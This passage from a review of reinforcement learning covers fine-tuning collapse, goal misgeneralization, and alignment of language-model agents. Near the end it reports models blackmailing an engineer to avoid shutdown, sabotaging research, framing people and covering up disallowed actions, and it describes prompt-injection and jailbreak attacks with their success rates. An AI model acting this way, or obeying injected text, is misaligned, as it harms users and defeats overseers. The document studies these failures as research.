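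Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, use an example of this kind to explain why agents often get worse when live training begins. They started several existing methods from near-optimal policies for simulated robots, and every method lost performance on at least one of two tasks. When they continued training with SAC, performance fell almost to random on two of three tasks before recovering. After 10,000 updates, SAC had shifted towards actions that the original critic rated highly but the original policy avoided, which fits their explanation.

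More cautious algorithms mostly prevented the drop but often learned much more slowly. Wang and colleagues therefore propose keeping a frozen copy of the old policy alongside one that learns, and choosing between them at each step based on recent performance. This greatly reduced the losses while still letting the agent improve.

### Conservative and calibrated critics

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, deliberately lowers the estimates for actions that the data don't support. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, write its loss as

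$$L = \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $y$ is the critic's usual training target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of recorded actions. The two effects cancel when the policy's actions match the data. The policy therefore stops favoring an untried action just because its value was arbitrarily high. But the penalty applies only in states that appear in the data, so it wouldn't directly correct the estimate of 20 in the example above.

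CQL can also make the estimates much too low. Suppose the pretrained policy's usual action earns 10, but CQL estimates its value at −5. During live training, the agent tries another action and earns 3. Since 3 is more than −5, the policy moves towards the worse action. In a simulated pick-and-place task, Nakamoto and colleagues found that a CQL agent's success rate fell when live training began, and recovered as its Q-values rose to a realistic scale.

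Their method, Cal-QL, sets a floor below which the penalty no longer pushes. It replaces $Q(s,a)$ in the first term of the penalty with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\, V^\mu(s)\big)$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of a reference policy $\mu$, usually the one that produced the data. The algorithm can estimate this value by adding up the rewards recorded after each state. A critic is "calibrated" if it values the learned policy at least as highly as the reference policy.

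If the recorded behaviour earned 6 in the example, the penalty stops lowering the estimate at 6, and the action that earns 3 no longer looks attractive. An action that earns 8 would still look attractive, although it is worse than the usual one. Calibration therefore protects the agent only from policies worse than the recorded behaviour, which is little protection if that behaviour was poor.

Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks. In these experiments, the agent kept training on the old data alongside its new experience.

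### Unlearning, forgetting and warm-up

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning when the old data are no longer available. They call an early drop in performance *unlearning* if the agent may still recover, and use *forgetting* for cases where training has destroyed the pretrained starting point so thoroughly that recovery is nearly impossible.

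One test used a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to operate appliances and move objects. The success rates of agents trained with CQL and with IQL, another offline method, fell almost to 0% and never recovered. The Cal-QL agent's success rate also fell, but recovered to roughly its original level.

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues varied the share of old data in the Cal-QL agent's batches from 0 to 25%. With less old data, the critic's prediction errors on the old dataset grew and its Q-values on that dataset diverged. Its errors on new data stayed small, so the critic was fitting the new data while losing what it had learned from the old.

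The Q-values for new experience also fell too low at first. A new transition often leads to a state and action that the old data didn't cover, where conservative training has left a very low estimate. The update carries part of this low value back to the previous step. Zhou and colleagues call the result a "downward spiral". The process is the same as in the example with action B, except that the estimates are now too low instead of too high.

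Their remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning or WSRL, works as follows:

1. Load the pretrained policy and critic, and discard the old data.
2. Let the frozen policy act for 5,000 steps, and store the results in an empty replay buffer.
3. Train both networks with SAC, without a conservative penalty, using ten critics and four updates per step.

The warm-up data give the critic examples of what happens in the states where the agent will begin learning. Without the warm-up, agents did worse or their results varied more between runs. The warm-up also worked better than starting with the same number of old transitions.

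A real robot arm had to insert a plastic block into a frame. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in all 20 after 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning. SERL, which samples half of each batch from the old data, succeeded in none after 50 minutes. This comparison covers only one task, and SERL had to learn its policy from scratch.

WSRL agents still unlearned at first but recovered quickly. The pretrained critic sped up learning in mazes, where the old data covered a wide range of situations, but added little on some tasks with narrower data.

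### Does the collapse start in the critic or the policy?

The critic's value estimates determine which actions the policy learns to prefer, and the policy determines what data the critic receives. An error in either can therefore damage the other, which makes it hard to tell where a collapse began. Four recent studies give different answers, partly because they tested different situations.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compares the pretrained policy's average return with that of the dataset. It predicts that training should stay close to the policy or the dataset, whichever has the higher return, and that the choice should matter little if the returns are about equal. The paper tests this on 21 combinations of task and dataset, with three pretraining methods and ten runs per setting.

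| Which was better at the start? | Settings | Staying close to the policy won | No clear difference | Staying close to the data won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 of the 63 settings, and the opposite happened in only 3. Always choosing to stay close to the policy would have been right in 27. A simple comparison of returns is therefore a useful guide to which method to try.

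To explain the pattern, the researchers tracked the critic in representative cases. When the dataset was better than the policy and training used only new data after a warm-up, the critic's error on the old data exceeded 1,000 within 100,000 steps, and its Q-values diverged. When the policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the Q-values didn't diverge. But keeping or removing old data affects the policy as well as the critic, so this comparison doesn't show that the critic failed first.

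In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (July 2026), Dong, Polonsky and colleagues gave agents the same pretrained policy and either a pretrained critic or one with random weights. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, the pretrained critic gave little or no lasting advantage, and on several it slowed learning.

They argue that the pretrained critic estimates the wrong quantity, because it predicts returns under the pretrained policy rather than under a better one. Suppose a robot can turn left or right. After a left turn, the pretrained policy earns 4, while a better policy would earn 10. A right turn earns 6 with either policy. A critic that correctly predicts the pretrained policy's returns rates the right turn higher, but the best plan is to turn left and learn to act better afterwards. The critic's predictions are correct for the pretrained policy, so there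 is no error to correct until the policy changes.

Dong and colleagues tested the argument with a policy that already succeeded almost every time. Its critic still ranked actions differently from critics trained by live reinforcement learning, but the difference was fairly small, so it may not fully explain why pretraining helped so little. Another likely reason is that the agents had only 10 to 100 demonstrations per task, and those for three of the tasks were all successful, so a critic could learn little about which actions to avoid.

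To fix this, they train several policies on the same data and let each of them act before learning begins. The policies make different choices, so the critic is trained on more alternatives in similar situations. This raised performance by an average of 26% over a pretrained critic, but it required collecting the extra episodes.

The old demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer throughout these experiments, so the results don't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who studied what happens when the old data are gone.

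*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, October 2026) traced the collapse to the policy. The study used agents with a generative model trained to imitate the actions in a dataset. In the simplest design, the model proposes several actions and the critic picks the best. Many methods keep training this model by imitation during live learning, but once the old data are gone, it can only imitate the agent's own recent actions.

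Islam and colleagues describe the collapse as a chain of events. The model forgets the older behaviour within the first 100,000 steps and proposes less varied actions. The agent then visits fewer kinds of states, and the critic, trained on this narrower data, gets worse at distinguishing good situations from bad ones. The imitation loss doesn't act on the critic directly, so it can harm the critic only through the data the agent collects.

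Their remedy is to freeze the model that proposes actions and keep training the critic. They tested this with three algorithms on 35 tasks. The table shows one algorithm's success rates after a million live steps, depending on when the imitation training stopped.

| Imitation stopped after | Moving two cubes | Ant playing football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 85% | 71% |
| 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
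| 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

A warm-up of 25,000 steps prevented the worst collapse, but agents with a frozen model still did much better. Freezing helps only if the model can represent several good actions in the same state. When the researchers replaced the model with a simpler policy centred on one action, the agent failed to learn.

This is strong evidence that continued imitation can start a collapse. But imitation can't explain why the CQL agents collapsed in the kitchen, because CQL doesn't use it to train its policy.

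In November 2026, Cho, Im and colleagues tested the critic explanation directly in *ANCHOR*, using CQL agents without old data. A penalty for changing the critic's preferences between actions slowed the critic's changes, but the agents still collapsed. They also tracked how often the critic wrongly preferred the new policy's actions, how large its preference errors were, and how abruptly its values changed. None of these measures reliably predicted collapse across four tasks.

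These results suggest that rapid change in the critic isn't the whole problem. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may still contribute to it. Slowing its changes can't help if its original estimates were wrong, and may even delay their correction.

Their own method, ANCHOR, restrains the policy instead. It uses the same kind of KL penalty that keeps other learners close to an expert, with the pretrained policy as the expert, and lowers the penalty's weight on a fixed schedule:

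$$\beta_t = \beta_0 \max\!\left(1 - \frac{t}{T},\, 0\right)$$

The weight starts at $\beta_0$ and reaches zero after $T$ steps. On some tasks, ANCHOR also keeps a weak version of CQL's penalty on the critic.

The table shows average success rates on six tasks, with five runs per task and no old data. The early drop is the fall from the starting success rate to the lowest point in the first 100,000 steps. PORL, another method in the comparison, discards the pretrained critic and trains a new one.

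| Method | Start | Early drop | After 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 points | 95.7% |
| WSRL | 45.0% | 36.7 points | 84.2% |
| PORL | 48.8% | 47.3 points | 79.2% |
| Cal-QL | 44.3% | 34.5 points | 69.2% |
| CQL | 41.3% | 38.5 points | 61.7% |
| IQL | 27.8% | 23.7 points | 18.5% |

ANCHOR lost about a quarter of its initial success, while WSRL lost about four fifths. ANCHOR's advantage came mainly from the kitchen and pen-turning tasks. In one of the two mazes, WSRL lost slightly less than ANCHOR.

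Cho and colleagues chose the best of up to 18 settings of ANCHOR for each task but mostly used standard settings for the other methods, so the table probably overstates ANCHOR's lead. The penalty clearly matters, though, because the agents collapsed on all three tasks they examined when they removed it. Keeping it at full strength made the agents more stable, but they often improved less.

Cho and colleagues justify ANCHOR's penalty with a theorem about the critic. If the critic's estimates are accurate for the states and actions the old policy visits, they remain fairly accurate for a new policy that visits nearly the same ones. Restraining the policy may therefore work because it keeps the agent where the critic is reliable, so ANCHOR's success doesn't prove that the policy fails first.

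The remedies hold different things fixed, and some still need the old data:

| Remedy | What stays fixed | Old data needed during live training? |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | A floor under the conservative penalty | Yes, in its original form |
| WSRL | The policy, for the first 5,000 steps | No |
| Several starting policies | The policies, while they collect the first episodes | Kept in the tests |
| Frozen proposals | The model that proposes actions, throughout | No |
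| ANCHOR | Nothing completely, but the policy stays close to the old one at first | No |

This evidence suggests that the safest way to use a good pretrained policy is to keep the agent's behaviour close to it while the critic adjusts, then relax the restriction. Staying close to a poor policy preserves little of value. On a task where a robot hand had to move an object, the pretrained policy almost never succeeded, and neither ANCHOR nor any other method tested made progress.

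### When the dynamics change

All of these experiments used the same dynamics before and after the move. Cho and colleagues list changing dynamics among the conditions they didn't test, and Islam and colleagues suggest that a frozen model may have to adapt if the environment changes a lot.

Theory gives a limit on how far correct values can shift. If the policy and rewards stay the same, then

$$|V_{\text{new}}(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, D\, \Delta V$$

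Here $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new transition probabilities for any state and action, and $\Delta V$ is the gap between the highest and lowest old values. A change at one step can shift the value by at most $D\,\Delta V$, and the factor in front adds up the discounted effects of all later steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a change of $D = 0.01$ can shift a value by at most 9% of $\Delta V$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same change can shift it by up to 99% of $\Delta V$, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for tasks with long horizons.

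Some remedies for the move to live interaction could make value estimates worse when the environment also changes. Old transitions keep the critic stable if the environment stays the same, but on a new floor they describe the wrong physics, and drawing half of each batch from them would keep pulling the estimates towards the old values. Cal-QL's lower bound has a similar problem. If the reference policy earned 6 on the old floor but earns only 2 on the new one, the penalty stops lowering the estimate at 6, which is too high.

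Staying close to the old policy helps only if that policy still works. A robot that walks well on carpet may fall on ice, and a penalty for changing its gait would slow its adaptation. A warm-up seems more likely to help in the new setting, since it trains the critic on real transitions from the ice. But those transitions cover only the states the old policy reaches, and the robot may fall while collecting them.

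Domain randomization trains the critic on many versions of the physics, but a critic whose inputs don't reveal which version it is in can only learn an average value across them. If a state is worth 10 on a dry floor and 2 on a wet one, and both floors are equally common in training, the critic's estimate will be about 6, which is wrong on both.

A direct test would be to pretrain agents under one set of dynamics, continue training under another, and compare the pretrained critic with a new one, starting both from the same policy. Dong and colleagues compared critics this way but did not change the dynamics.

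### When the opponent changes

An agent that has trained against several opponents separately may later face one of them without knowing which. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, propose reusing its old value estimates without further training. Their method, Q-Mixing, averages them:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(s,a) = \sum_i p_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

An action's average value is $\sum_i p_i Q_i$, where $Q_i$ is the value learned against opponent $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability of facing that opponent. Suppose an action is worth 10 against a cautious opponent and 0 against an aggressive one. If 70% of opponents are cautious, its average value is 7. If that share falls to 20%, the average falls to 2, and the agent can immediately switch to another action.

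The average is exact when the game consists of a single decision. In longer games it can be wrong, because the agent may learn more about its opponent as it plays. Each $Q_i$ assumes that the agent knows which opponent it faces and will respond correctly from then on.

Suppose an agent must choose left or right against one of two equally likely opponents. Left earns 10 points of reward against the first opponent, right earns 10 against the second, and the wrong choice earns nothing. Before choosing, the agent can give up 1 point to find out which opponent it faces.

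| | Pay to find out | Choose without finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Value against either opponent, if known | 9 | 10 |
| Q-Mixing's estimate | 9 | 10 |
| True average return | 9 | 5 |

Both old estimates were learned against a known opponent, where buying the information is a waste, so both favour skipping it. An agent that uses their average in the new setting also skips it, and loses 4 points a game.

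Smith and colleagues partly address this with a classifier that estimates the probability of each opponent from the agent's current observations. These probabilities replace the fixed $p_i$, so the agent can respond to evidence it has already seen. The classifier doesn't account for evidence the agent could gather later. In the example, it has no evidence before the first move, so the agent still wouldn't pay. A more complete version of the method plans for future evidence, but it requires an accurate model of the game and of every opponent.

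The researchers tested Q-Mixing in a simple football game on a small grid, against five opponents whose policies were frozen. They trained one agent for 300,000 steps against an equal mixture of all five, and for Q-Mixing they divided the same number of steps among the opponents. Across 860 different mixtures, Q-Mixing did slightly better overall, though its results varied a little more. The game was easy enough that the researchers expected both methods to beat almost every mixture.

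Q-Mixing could be useful in population methods such as PSRO, which repeatedly compute a response to a new mixture of known opponents. It helps much less against an opponent with a new strategy. For example, averaging several critics wouldn't correct KataGo's overestimate of its winning chances in ring positions if none of them had learned to evaluate rings.

The remedies for live training could also backfire against such an opponent. Keeping KataGo close to its old policy would preserve the moves that the attacker exploits. A warm-up against the attacker could provide games in which those moves lose, but none of the warm-up experiments described here included an opponent.

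## Does an agent keep its goal in a new setting?

An agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. This is called goal misgeneralization, and Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated it in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known experiment uses the game CoinRun.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The terrain varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the only reward was 10 for reaching it. When they moved the coin to random accessible places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

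Even an agent that couldn't see the coin would sometimes touch it by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and found that the trained agent missed it less often. The coin therefore seems to have somewhat influenced the trained agent's behaviour, though not enough for the agent to pursue it reliably.

They also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The varied terrain hadn't prevented the failure because the agent could still reach the coin in every level by running right. The agent needed training levels in which running right didn't always lead to the coin.

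### Corners, colours and keys

Running right is a proxy goal, meaning it leads to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found other proxy goals in three maze tasks.

In one experiment, an agent controlling a mouse was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training didn't fix this, and the agent relied on location until the region was quite large.

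In the second, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, so the agent had to choose between the target's shape and its colour. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and training did not distinguish between the two goals.

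In the third experiment, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

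### Two definitions

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns a low reward in a new setting but still acts as if it were pursuing some goal. To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first probability averages over possible goals $R$, and the second over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for reacting to observations. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. The agent counts as goal-directed if the first probability is higher on average.

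Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid. For paths that led efficiently to the target's old position, the goal explanation was typically about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the device explanation was more probable. But the researchers had constructed these paths to be clear examples of each kind. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so it can't settle a disputed case in a game like CoinRun.

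Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count an agent as capable of a task if it would need little extra training to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

Suppose the coin is on a high ledge that the agent can reach only with a jump it never learned, and the agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization under the first definition, since the agent earns no reward but is clearly pursuing a goal. Under the second, it is a failure of capability, because the agent can't make the jump. The original CoinRun result probably meets both definitions, because reaching a coin halfway through the level takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end.

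Shah and colleagues' definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then computed an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" first. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

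One of their reinforcement learning examples shows why skilfully pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than breaking down. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties.

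### Why training reward can't choose between goals

A policy that runs right and a policy that seeks the coin both earn a reward of 10 in every ordinary CoinRun level. Training adjusts a policy according to its reward, and the reward favours neither policy, however long training continues. Which one the agent learns depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and how easy each behaviour is to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxy goals often, because proxies can be simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback, as collecting keys does.

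A few exceptions may not change this. If the coin lies elsewhere in 1% of levels and the agent that runs right always misses it there, that agent still averages 9.9. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of training levels can distinguish the two goals, and training stops within $\epsilon$ of the best average return. If $\alpha \le \epsilon$, a policy that fully pursues the proxy can be among the acceptable results, though the theorem doesn't show that training will produce one.

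In an example from Shah and colleagues, the distinguishing evidence was present but too weak. Their agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields, which gave protection but no reward. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after destroying the monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did almost as well as one trained on the full 200.

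The agent's own progress can also create the new setting. In another task, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. Early in training, it was so bad at chopping that chopping more always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared the trees from most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

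### Goals or habits?

"Goal" may be too strong a word for what these agents have learned. The CoinRun agent could have a collection of habits, such as moving right and jumping at obstacles, without representing any destination. Shah and colleagues define a goal purely through behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to represent the goal or want anything. However, several goals can fit the same behaviour. Ordinary CoinRun play is consistent with both "run right" and "go to the end wall", and the permeable wall described earlier was needed to distinguish them.

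The habit explanation works fairly well for CoinRun, where one direction is always correct. It is less convincing for the mazes, because the mouse reached the corner through layouts it had never seen, which a fixed sequence of moves couldn't do.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such behaviour is orderly enough to deserve the name. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one target, and 96 on one target and then another. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

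If an agent has consistent preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

Suppose three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. An agent that preferred the third to the first would not fit these scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, although training had never rewarded any choice between two targets.

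This is good evidence that the agents' preferences were orderly. It doesn't prove that they had goals in a richer sense, because a simple attraction to crosses would also produce consistent scores. The difference may not matter much for predicting what an agent will do, unless someone blocks the usual route or offers a new means to the same end. An agent with a goal should handle either change, but an agent with a habit might not.

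Brown and Young also found that agents trained to seek one object still valued its features after training on another, even when the two objects had nothing in common. When the objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

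It is harder to predict which feature an agent learns. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but Langosco and colleagues' agent chose colour over shape. Brown and Young have had some success with a model that simulates how a few underlying preferences change during training. The model also predicted the effects of kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. All the agents were small networks in simple mazes.

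### How much variety is enough?

More varied training works if it separates the intended goal from the proxy, but the share of levels that must do so varies. In CoinRun, 2% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid mazes and trained agents on randomly drawn levels, of which between 0.001% and 10% distinguished the goal from the proxy. When the proxy was reaching a corner of the maze or collecting keys, agents misgeneralized until that share reached about 10%. When the proxy was reaching a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough.

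A designer who knows the proxy can add such levels. The other remedies are for cases where the designer doesn't know the proxy or can't easily add the levels.

### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, asked the language model GPT-4 to spot the problem and judge the agent's behaviour. They used the maze in which the cheese always lies near the upper right corner:

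1. Train the agent for two thirds of the planned 75 million steps.
2. Show GPT-4 examples of its paths and ask how its behaviour might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location.
3. Run the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and have GPT-4 compare pairs of paths.
4. Train a reward model, a network that predicts which path GPT-4 would prefer.
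5. Finish the agent's training in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the original reward.

The agent's return in mazes with randomly placed cheese was higher than under ordinary training for seven of the ten region sizes and about the same for the other three. The biggest improvement came at size 4. There was none at size 1 because the last stage used only the original mazes, where the cheese is always in the corner. Even if the reward model correctly penalises going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, that penalty never applies in these mazes.

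GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes itself, but it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a given path reached the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a sign that a language model can supervise an agent at a task the model can't do itself. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because half the paths in that test were successful and guessing would have scored 50%. The method also needs mazes with the cheese in new places. A designer who can build those and knows where the cheese is could more simply train the agent in them with the true reward.

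### Training on levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. Training then aims for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

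Here $\theta$ is a level and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in it. Consider a mouse that always runs to the corner:

| Level | Best possible return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximizes regret picks the second level, the only one that reveals the wrong goal, and it needs no information about the proxy to do so. If it only minimized return, it could equally pick the third level, from which the mouse can learn nothing.

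A policy within 0.01 of the best average return could fail completely in 1% of levels. In these mazes, a policy within 0.01 of the smallest worst-case regret loses at most 0.01 in any level, because a policy that sees the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy stays nearly optimal however the mixture of levels changes after training. Like other max-min guarantees, this one covers only levels the adversary was allowed to choose.

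In practice, the algorithm samples levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sampled levels have the cheese away from the corner. While the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in those 100, so the algorithm keeps them and trains the mouse on them repeatedly. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also randomly edits the levels it has kept, which produces more levels like them.

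In the corner task, every regret-based method led to the intended behaviour when only 1% of the sampled levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10%. The best method, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return for each level. A computer can work this out for a small grid maze, but not for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to use the best return the agent has earned in that level, but this estimate can be badly wrong. If the best possible return is 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 and earns 1 again, its estimated regret is 0 instead of 2. In the task with keys and chests, where an agent rarely did well by chance in the distinguishing levels, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling.

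The algorithm also can't select a kind of level that never appears. When the sample contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. Finally, the reward has to be correct in the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be in practice. A designer who had only imagined the cheese in the corner might reward the agent for reaching the corner, and minimizing regret would then train it to go there even when the cheese was elsewhere.

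### Values trained into language models

Developers of language models deliberately train values into their models, using written examples as well as reinforcement learning, but these values may not hold in new settings either. Anthropic found that the safety training of its Claude 4 models, which was mostly ordinary chat, did not carry over well to tasks where the model acts on its own using tools such as email. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in a story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on the name.

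In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to improve this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measuring how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Added training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
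| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples differ most from the test, since a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one before training to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the model made harmful choices 19% of the time.

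A low score on the test also didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Training on similar dilemmas lowered the score but didn't improve the results of separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice misbehaved least overall in those audits. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

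The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it wasn't a hard test of whether the values would last. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

Related work from Anthropic's research programmes gives mixed evidence. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same examples of good behaviour, and the models adopted different values because they had previously been trained on different documents. The same examples can thus be compatible with several sets of values, just as the coin at the end of the level was compatible with two goals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026)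 had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, but researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December 2026 post from Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

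The two accounts are compatible, though they differ in emphasis. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalization when they trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and their successes show only that some kinds of training can carry over. They credit their methods with making Claude far safer from Opus 4.5 onwards, while Lindsey, writing seven months later about a company that had adopted those methods, still describes narrow effects as common. Both can be right, because a model can improve on every available test and still behave badly in a situation that none of the tests resemble.

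## Do the same methods protect language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that read email, browse the web and edit files for a user. The model is the policy. It observes the conversation so far and acts by writing text, some of which runs tools such as a search engine or a calendar. Strangers write much of what these tools return, so anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can attack the agent.

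In an indirect prompt injection, the adversary hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, hoping the agent will follow it. An agent asked only to summarise a page might then send the user's private data to someone else. A direct injection is a chat message meant to override the developer's rules. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get help that the model should refuse.

### An adversary that writes text

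The perturbation budget for a camera image has no good equivalent for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a paragraph may change nothing. Threat models for language models instead limit where the attacker may write. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let the attacker alter one tool response or a few unprotected files and query the agent a limited number of times, and they automatically rejected attacks that broke these rules.

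An attacker's budget can also be measured in attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would have reached 86%, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

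Gradient attacks don't carry over well to language model agents. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that these agents alternate between writing text and calling tools, and an attacker can't compute a gradient through a tool call. Attackers use search or reinforcement learning instead, which can take hundreds of trial runs per task.

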